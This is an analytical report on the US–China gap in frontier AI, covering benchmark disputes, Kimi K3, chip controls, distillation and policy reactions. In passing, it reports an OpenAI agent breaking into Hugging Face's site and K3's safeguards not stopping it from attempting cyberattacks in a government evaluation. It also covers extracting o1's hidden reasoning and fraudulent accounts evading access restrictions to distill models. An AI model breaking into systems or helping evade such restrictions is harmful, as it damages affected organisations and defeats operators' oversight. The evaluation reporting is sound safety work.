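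Epoch also put the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The 8-point gap and Epoch's lag in months can both be right if Epoch counted the months from the first closed model to outscore each open one. That closed model usually scores a few points higher than the open one, so the frontier is further ahead in score than the number of months suggests.

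### The dispute over private tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 much closer to the frontier, level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. The longer lag that CAISI found came largely from three of its nine benchmarks. CAISI had built two of them, PortBench and a set of hacking challenges. The third was a set of abstract puzzles that its makers mostly keep secret. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 percentage points on these three benchmarks and four points on the other six.

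Outsiders can't check PortBench's tasks for errors or see whether they happen to suit American models. CAISI is also not neutral. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented CAISI's first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates".

The argument for private tests is that public ones can make trailing models look better than they are. A company can practise on a test that everyone knows, and the answers may end up in its training data by accident. It can also choose which results to publish. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to check that it was running V4 properly.

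The limit of 100% does not fully explain why V4 did so much better on the public tests. V4 solved 74% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. By CAISI's overall ratings, GPT-5.5 should have solved about 97%, but it solved 81%. Some tasks may be faulty, which would hold down every model's score. If that isn't the reason, V4 really was closer to GPT-5.5 on this public test than on the private ones. DeepSeek could have prepared for the public test, or CAISI's private tests could have covered V4's weaknesses, but the scores alone cannot show which.

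Epoch's index, which CAISI does not control, provides a check on CAISI's estimate. V4 scores 149.2 on it, between two OpenAI models from June and August 2025, which implies a lag of 8.6 to 10.5 months. This is at least as long as the eight months CAISI estimated, so CAISI's private tests probably did not create the gap.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's seven-week-old Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the strongest public model, on 12. scaling01 accepted that K3's coding was comparable to that of the best American models, but thought the benchmarks too narrow to show more than that. Two-thirds tested vision or work as an agent, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself. None tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents.

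Independent indexes gave different estimates of how far K3 trailed American models. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, and scaling01 calculated from the firm's scores that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines put the lag at 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 months on Epoch's. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on Epoch's.

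The indexes differ because they weigh tasks differently. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. Epoch estimates how hard each test is, so a model gains less from doing well on tests that many others also pass. K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a hard test of research-level mathematics, where it trailed an American model from seven months earlier. scaling01 preferred Epoch's index as a measure of general capability and considered Artificial Analysis's a measure of everyday usefulness.

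Customers choose models for everyday work, so a six-week lag in that work could put heavy commercial pressure on American companies. The five-month lag in general capability is a better guide to how soon a Chinese company could build a system as dangerous as the best American ones.

The gap was wide in hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so real companies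 would be harder targets.

In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, for an average of 20 flaws, and K3 for none. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would help an attacker less. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes called their findings preliminary and based K3's overall cyber rating on the browser test alone.

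### Models the public cannot use

Comparing only public models can make the American lead look shorter than it is. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it the following April. The first Chinese model to pass o3's score on Epoch's index was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. At R1's release, China was one to four months behind the best model that people could use, but it needed another year to match the best one OpenAI had announced. The April version of o3 may have been better than the December one, in which case this comparison somewhat overstates the gap.

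Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found serious weaknesses in widely used software, is a more recent example. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it. The company announced it on 7 April for a restricted group of users, and released the related Fable 5 to the public in June. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index.

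Counting Mythos Preview lengthens K3's backward-looking lag only from 4.4 months to 4.7, because Anthropic's employees received it just nine days before the first public American model to beat K3's score came out on 5 March. The forward-looking gap is much longer. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reached 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 12 months after its employees first used it. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, pointed to about nine months after the announcement.

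scaling01 thought American companies tested their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese companies did, which might add another month to the true lead. He also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished stronger models by July and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty over their cyber and weapons-related abilities. If so, K3 appeared to catch up partly because the leaders had paused their releases.

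### The outlook in November 2026

By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping Chinese companies from using *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 19 November, a new American rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported from anonymous sources that Z.AI had missed its November date for releasing its next flagship model, partly because of the blocks on distillation. The chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to foreign computing power.

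DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow from 3–6 months to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

If the researchers are right, the new obstacles would return China to a nine-month lag, roughly where it was before K3. In May, CAISI put V4 eight months behind, and Epoch's scores imply a lag of more than nine months in January 2026.

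Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because the frontier advances while a company's best model stays the same. Releasing a model every six months adds three months to a company's average lag, and releasing one every 12 months adds six. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because several companies release models at different times.

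The present lag is a poor guide to how long American companies could slow down, for instance to do more safety work, before Chinese companies caught up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, pointed out that Chinese capabilities come partly from China's own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American sources, including through distillation of American models. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies that depended heavily on them would slow down too, while those that relied mainly on their own resources would keep closing the gap.

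### What R1 and K3 did to the gap

The table shows the gap before and after each release, calculated from Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. The lower number of months counts from the first American model to reach the Chinese score, and the higher number counts from the previous American record.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Points behind the best American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
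| 19 January 2025, the day before R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 9.6 | 4.2–7.0 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 |
| 20 January 2026, a year after R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 9.2–9.7 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 |
| 15 July 2026, the day before K3 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.9 | 7.1–7.9 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |
| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5.9–6.8 |

R1 cut the gap by about two-thirds in points and brought China closer to the frontier than K3 later did. OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025 left R1 7.3 points behind, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement in three months. A year after R1's release, the lag in months was longer than it had been the day before R1 came out. Kimi K2.5 shortened it again a week later, but only to about what it had been before R1. Checking the lag only on the days of famous Chinese releases would give about three or four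 months, while Epoch's average is seven.

K3 reduced the lag by about two and a half months. That estimate is uncertain because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and five points correspond to about four months of progress at the frontier. By 1 September, no other Chinese model on Epoch's list had passed K3, and the lag had grown by a month and a half just because time had passed. K3 will not be a year old until July 2027, so it is too early to know whether its effect will last longer than R1's.

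## Explanations of the release and what each predicts about the lead

R1 trailed the best publicly available American model by one to four months. How long DeepSeek could stay that close depended on why R1 was so good. The gap should have stayed small if outsiders had underestimated DeepSeek's engineers, but grown again if DeepSeek had relied on chips it could not replace. Commentators offered five main explanations. Several can be true at once, but each leads to a different forecast of the lead.

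### A more able rival

The strongest evidence of DeepSeek's skill is V3, the model on which R1 was built. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes doing much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are fast to process but imprecise. The company said it was the first to show that this technique works at such a scale. It also kept chips computing while they exchanged data, which reduced the effect of the slow connections on its H800s. The main training run took less than two months, and the team never had to go back to an earlier saved version. Amodei, who heads a competitor, called the innovations genuine and impressive.

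Other Chinese companies have since surprised people. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasted the three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul argued that because so many companies could produce a strong release, one can surprise even people who follow China closely.

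But American companies also have skilled researchers, and more computing power for them to use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. AI companies also use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with more of it can test more ideas. Epoch AI therefore saw no reason to expect companies with less computing power to innovate much faster. Because DeepSeek published its methods, its rivals could also adopt them.

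If underestimated skill had been the main cause, Chinese companies should have stayed within a few months of the frontier or passed it. By January 2026 the lag had grown to more than nine months. Moonshot's K3 cut it to about five months in July, which fits Gul's view that many companies are capable better than the idea that DeepSeek was exceptional.

### An easier task for everyone

A rival's success can also show that a problem is easier than people thought. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a research race in which firms do not know the success rate, which is the chance that a firm still working will succeed in the next short period. When one firm completes an early stage, the other falls behind and becomes less likely to win. But the other firm also learns that the stage is probably easier than it had feared, so it can expect to finish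 sooner.

Suppose a firm thinks the chance of completing the stage in any month is either 20% (the easy case) or 2% (the hard case) for every firm, and considers the two cases equally likely. It expects to need 5 months in the easy case and 50 in the hard one, or 27.5 on average. In the first month, its rival succeeds but the firm does not. This result was about eight times as likely in the easy case (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) as in the hard one (0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196). The firm should now put the probability of the easy case at 89% and expect to need about 10 more months. Its expected wait has dropped by almost two-thirds, even though it has fallen behind.

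Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that if nobody succeeds, firms in such a race grow more pessimistic over time, invest less and may give up. Song and Zhao pointed out that the good news in Choi's model reaches the other firm only because neither firm can hide a success.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed DeepSeek that such a model was possible. Epoch AI compared the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less computing power. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1. Earlier, in biology, a small academic team similarly came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

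Companies without a reasoning model learned from R1 that rewarding correct answers was enough to produce one, and they got a written description of the method. The computer scientist Huan Sun thought that R1 might have inspired almost all of 2025's reinforcement-learning work on language models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. OpenAI had less to learn from R1 because it already knew that the approach worked.

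An easier task helps the leader as well as the laggard, so it does not let the laggard overtake. It can still shorten the lead in months. If the leader is two steps ahead and each step takes three months instead of six, the lead falls from 12 months to six, though the laggard is still two steps behind. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI noted that a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model, while the leader moved on. This explanation therefore predicts a faster race with many followers and the same countries in the same order, which is roughly what happened.

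### Chips bought before or around the controls

DeepSeek first disclosed what R1 had cost to train in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company had used 512 H800 chips, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these costs, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
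| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek had first tried the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's older A100 chips. It had not previously acknowledged owning A100s, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. Nvidia had introduced the A100 two years before the export controls began.

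DeepSeek may have owned many more chips than these runs needed. Amodei cited a report, which he could not confirm, that it had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, the family that includes the H800. He put their cost at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American companies had at most two to three times as many. That many chips could supply the 2.9 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 in about two and a half days. If the report was right, DeepSeek had plenty of computing power left for the experiments behind the two models.

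The reported fleet contained H800, H20 and H100 chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek probably bought its H800s before then. The H20 was still legal to sell to China when R1 came out. Sales of the H100 to China had been banned since its release, so any H100s that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

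Some people thought a shortage of chips had helped DeepSeek. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei doubted the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because he did not think the company had far fewer resources than its American rivals.

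If old stock and smuggling explain R1, the gap should widen as frontier companies move to newer and much larger clusters. Amodei expected this because he thought a buyer could hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

By April 2026, the gap in the computation used to train models had grown, though Epoch AI did not consider the change dramatic and guessed that the gap in total computing power had hardly changed. That gap was already large, since Anthropic alone had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres, until the American rule of November 2026 restricted this. LongCat 2.0 is evidence against a steadily widening gap, because Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

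### Learning from American models

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking OpenAI's system into revealing o1's hidden chain of thought.

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such answers on purpose. Those pages could not have included o1's reasoning, because DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI announced o1.

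DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm the denial. Sun considered the denial as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not rule out copying, but he noted that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's recipe worked without copying. Distillation is also a poor explanation for R1-Zero's progress in mathematics, since DeepSeek reported giving that model no reasoning examples.

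The accusations of 2026 mostly concern later models. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI believed that DeepSeek was using American models' outputs to train R1's successor. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo quoted OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by disguising their requests through third-party services.

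Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and so was not evidence that export controls had failed. Anthropic competes with these companies and has consistently supported the controls.

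Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, replied in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That many could meaningfully improve a model, since one stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion. But he did not think distillation was crucial, partly because in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, which a company needs its own chips to generate. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes distillation as a good starting point for reasoning but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

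Epoch AI estimated that distillation could cut the computing power a company needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, with R1 as the teacher. A model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of AIME problems, not far below R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%.

A company that depends on distillation should stay behind the models it learns from, and fall further behind if it loses access to them. Lambert thought such a company might still occasionally pull ahead. His reason was that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet had once outperformed the larger Claude Opus, whose outputs he believed had helped train it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent companies than for big companies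 with their own data. Lambert added in *How distillation is used today* that companies can now distill the best open-weight models, which makes access to Claude or GPT less important.

Distillation might also make a model look more capable on well-known tests than it is. In a 2026 memo reported by ASIS International, the White House official Michael Kratsios warned that foreign companies could use distillation to build products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks. DeepSeek V4's weaker results on the US government's private tests are consistent with this, but training specifically for the public tests could have produced the same pattern.

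The blocks that American companies had put in place by November 2026 are the first real test of what happens when access ends, and Z.AI's delayed model may be an early sign of their effect. But the new rule on foreign data centres came at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell whether the blocks or the rule caused any slowdown.

### A new method that was still cheap

Amodei explained R1 mainly by its timing. His argument starts from the premise that each tenfold increase in training spending brings roughly the same improvement in performance. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

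Better methods also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of performance, which is why Amodei saw V3 as an expected point on a falling cost curve. But companies use the savings to train better models and spend more in total, so building a frontier model does not become cheap.

R1 was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, a method companies had only begun to use in 2024 and were all still spending little on. Raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Almost any serious company could afford that, so several that already had a strong underlying model could match the leader. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as companies increased their spending on this training to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

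Rising costs would reopen the gap between the two countries only if American companies could buy many more chips than Chinese ones. Amodei expected American companies to have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and thought that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting as many.

DeepSeek's later disclosures support part of this account. Amodei had guessed that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed, and DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $284,000. But his account explains R1 better than V3, because it assumes a strong underlying model. DeepSeek's skill and chips are still needed to explain how it built that model.

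A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a forum copy of the essay, wondered whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero. The team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. If DeepSeek had discovered something that American companies did not know, R1 was more than a copy of o1. OpenAI had published too little about o1's training for outsiders to tell whether DeepSeek had done so.

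The gap did reopen within three months, when OpenAI released o3. This supports Amodei less than it seems to, because OpenAI had announced o3 more than a month before he wrote, so anyone who had seen the announcement could expect R1's near-match to end soon. The chip and distillation explanations also allowed for a wider gap, so the reopening is mainly evidence against the idea that DeepSeek had caught up through skill.

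The gap has not kept growing as companies scaled up. Measured in points, it was slightly smaller a year after R1's release than on the day before it, and K3 later narrowed it further. Good reasoning models also did not become limited to a few rich companies, since Moonshot, Z.AI, Alibaba and others all built them. Chinese companies may have kept pace because their disadvantage in computing power had not grown much. Epoch AI thought this disadvantage could grow soon, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, also said the gap might be widening.

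### Combining the explanations

A simple formula shows how these causes could work together. Let *R* be the leader's advantage in computing power, *s* the factor by which the laggard reduces that advantage through skill, copying and distillation, and *g* the yearly growth in the leader's effective computing power, counting both bigger budgets and better methods. If all three stay constant,

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\log(R/s)}{\log g}$$

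Suppose the leader has ten times the computing power, the laggard makes up a factor of three, and the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year. The lag is then 6.3 months. It would be 12 months if the laggard could no longer make up any of the difference, or if it still made up a factor of three but the leader's advantage grew from 10 times to 30. At a crossover point, both sides can run the same training, so *R* is close to 1 and the laggard needs only the time it takes to copy the method.

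These inputs are rough, so the closeness of 6.3 months to the measured average of seven is partly luck. R1 could not settle the forecast by itself because, under the formula, a short lag can come from either a small difference in computing power or a laggard that is good at making up for a large one. These two causes respond to different policies. The table compares each explanation's prediction with what had happened by early December 2026.

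| Explanation | Prediction about the lead | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek was more able than people believed | It stays at a few months or disappears | The lag exceeded nine months a year later; another company, Moonshot, then cut it to about five |
| The task was easier for everyone | Many companies follow quickly, but the leader speeds up too | Several companies matched o1 within months, and American companies stayed ahead |
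| DeepSeek used chips bought before or around the controls | It grows as training needs newer and more numerous chips | The gap in training computation grew modestly; the effect of the November 2026 rule is not yet known |
| DeepSeek learned from American models | China stays behind, and falls further back if it loses access | China stayed behind; Z.AI missed a release date after the blocks, but chip limits may also be to blame |
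| The leader had just started on a new method | The gap closes briefly, then reopens as spending grows | It reopened within three months but did not keep growing |

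## Whether surprise releases made the race more intense

A shorter lead makes the race more intense only if people act differently because of it, and talk of a race is poor evidence that they do. In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek-R1 came out, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan. The plan described the United States as competing for world leadership in AI and set out how to win, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). R1 may not have prompted the plan, because on 23 January 2025, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, Trump had already ordered officials to write it.

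Many other decisions that followed R1 were also probable without it, which makes them weak evidence that it changed the race.

### OpenAI's promise to bring releases forward

On 27 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive in a post on X and explicitly promised to speed up in response, saying OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But Altman had already set the end of January as the target when OpenAI first showed the model on 20 December.

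Suppose an observer thought OpenAI was 85% likely to release o3-mini by 31 January if it was keeping to its old schedule, and 95% likely if it was hurrying. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1. If the observer had thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI was hurrying, the on-time release should have raised that only to 53%.

Two days after o3-mini, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI had not announced a date for it, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman brought it forward. The full o3 is even weaker evidence of a release being brought forward. In February, Altman planned to include it in the later GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He changed his mind in April. By then Google had also released a strong new model, but Altman said the reason was the difficulty of finishing GPT-5.

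R1 had a clearer effect on how open OpenAI was. In an online question session on 31 January, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing models and that he expected it to keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. Within a week, OpenAI began showing users a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had kept its best-known models closed for more than five years, and Altman questioned that policy in a week when a free Chinese model was drawing wide attention, which is hard to explain without R1. But publishing weights does not itself advance the frontier, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's strongest model.

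### Spending plans and Stargate

Investors feared in January 2025 that American companies would buy fewer chips. The companies planned to spend more instead, but most of the big announcements came before the market shock, so they were not a reaction to it. Microsoft announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. Meta announced on 24 January that it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025.

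Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project, on 21 January, one day after R1's release. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle could not have put together a programme of that size in a day, and builders had been working on its first site, in Texas, since 2024.

In the second week after the shock, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from about $53 billion the year before, and Amazon about $100 billion, up from about $83 billion. Both companies said customers wanted more computing power than they could supply. That would have been reason enough to spend more even without DeepSeek. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on 29 January that it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for spending.

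R1's cheap method suggested that companies needed fewer chips, which was a reason to cut their budgets. But it also showed that they had a close rival, which was a reason to build faster. If the two effects were about equal, budgets would be about what they would have been without R1. So although the announcements rule out a large cut, they do not show that fear of DeepSeek had no effect.

### Washington's policy in 2025

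In his order of 23 January, Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to write the plan and to review everything that agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI (Counsel Stack reproduces the text). The Republican Party had already promised, in its 2024 election platform, to repeal Biden's order. Even without DeepSeek, the new administration would almost certainly have loosened AI policy and described AI development as a race.

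R1 could have influenced the plan's contents, because officials had six months after its release to write them. One part encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that the world does not come to depend on models that reflect other countries' values. R1 was the best-known example of that danger, so it probably made this part more prominent. But even this was a modest change, since Biden's Commerce Department had advised in 2024 against restricting open weights.

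Later measures had less to do with China. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws because they were inconsistent and costly to comply with.

### Permission to sell Nvidia chips

The US government first tightened its export controls and then loosened them, which suggests that fear of a short lead did not drive its trade policy. In April 2025 it required a licence for sales to China of the H20, the strongest chip that Nvidia could still sell there, which in practice stopped the sales. In July it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

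People on both sides of this argument could cite R1. Amodei thought it made export controls more important. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny the Chinese company Huawei a protected market. R1 supported Sacks's argument to the extent that it suggested the controls were not working.

But the government had other reasons to change course. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person, and the commerce secretary linked the H20 decision to negotiations over Chinese exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. R1 also doesn't explain well why the policy reversed within three months. The permissions may have mattered a great deal to the race, since more chips help Chinese companies stay close, but there is little reason to think R1 caused them.

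### Beijing and China's developers

The Chinese government noticed DeepSeek before most Americans did. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, so officials must have invited him before the release. In February he joined other business leaders at a meeting with President Xi Jinping in Beijing. In March the government announced a fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies.

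In 2017 Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in March 2024 it launched an "AI Plus" programme to spread the technology through the economy. The fund continued this policy. R1 probably gave officials more confidence in the policy and made private technology companies more welcome in Beijing than they had been for several years.

Chinese companies changed course more sharply. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models. Within four weeks of R1's release, Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next main models. Local governments and state companies began using DeepSeek's models in the same weeks. Later in February, Alibaba pledged to invest 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten.

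Baidu's reversal is easy to attribute to R1, because a free rival had made Baidu's old business model hard to sustain. Alibaba's pledge is harder to attribute to R1, because the company must have started preparing a plan of that size before R1's release. Still, R1 seems to have increased competition within China more than between the two countries.

### Reactions to Kimi K3

Reactions to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 came faster and were more political. Within a day of the launch, Sacks called Chinese gains concerning, criticised American regulation and wrote "This is how you lose the AI race", according to *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). The same day, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, also responded that day, comparing a trillion dollars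 of American investment with China's much smaller spending, and wanted Congress to investigate (Constantin, 2026).

People used the same release to argue for less regulation and more immigration, and to question the industry's budgets. Sacks and Marcus had held their views for years. When people draw different conclusions from one event, and each conclusion matches what they already believed, the event probably changed few minds about what to do.

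Washington was still surprised. On 22 July, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, much less than the five months on Epoch's index. Officials had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, doubted that "anybody truly knows what's going on".

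The question of access to American models was urgent because the government had been slowing the leader down. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, with few clear rules. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. K3 gave opponents of these restrictions a strong argument.

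On 23 July the dispute moved to how Moonshot had built the model. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers saw no evidence of distillation and pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

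By 28 July, people in Silicon Valley were arguing about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models, which were gaining users abroad (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A commentary from that day, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), argued that a ban would backfire. Developers elsewhere would keep using the models, putting American researchers at a disadvantage, and the threat of cyberattacks would remain. A ban could also undo progress in talks with Beijing about AI safety. The commentary added that defenders use these models too. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 in its response when an OpenAI agent broke into the site that month.

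In November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. K3 may have contributed to this rule, because officials had accused Moonshot of getting around the chip controls. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access to such chips in January, six months before K3, and American companies had accused Chinese rivals of distillation long before the launch. K3 probably added urgency to measures that already had support. These measures are a form of competition, but they work by slowing the lagging rival rather than by speeding up American AI development.

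### Calls to slow down

K3 probably did not make American laboratories desperate to speed up, since their employees asked for a way to slow AI development that same month. On 28 July, 12 days after the launch, they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By that evening it had 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei signed it. According to The Decoder, the letter asked for the means to slow development if necessary and did not call for a pause.

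The signatories worried mainly about the automation of AI research, which could make systems more capable faster than people learn to understand or control them. But they wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter is therefore evidence of both intense competition and a wish to limit it. It does not show how much of the pressure came from China, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also competing with one another.

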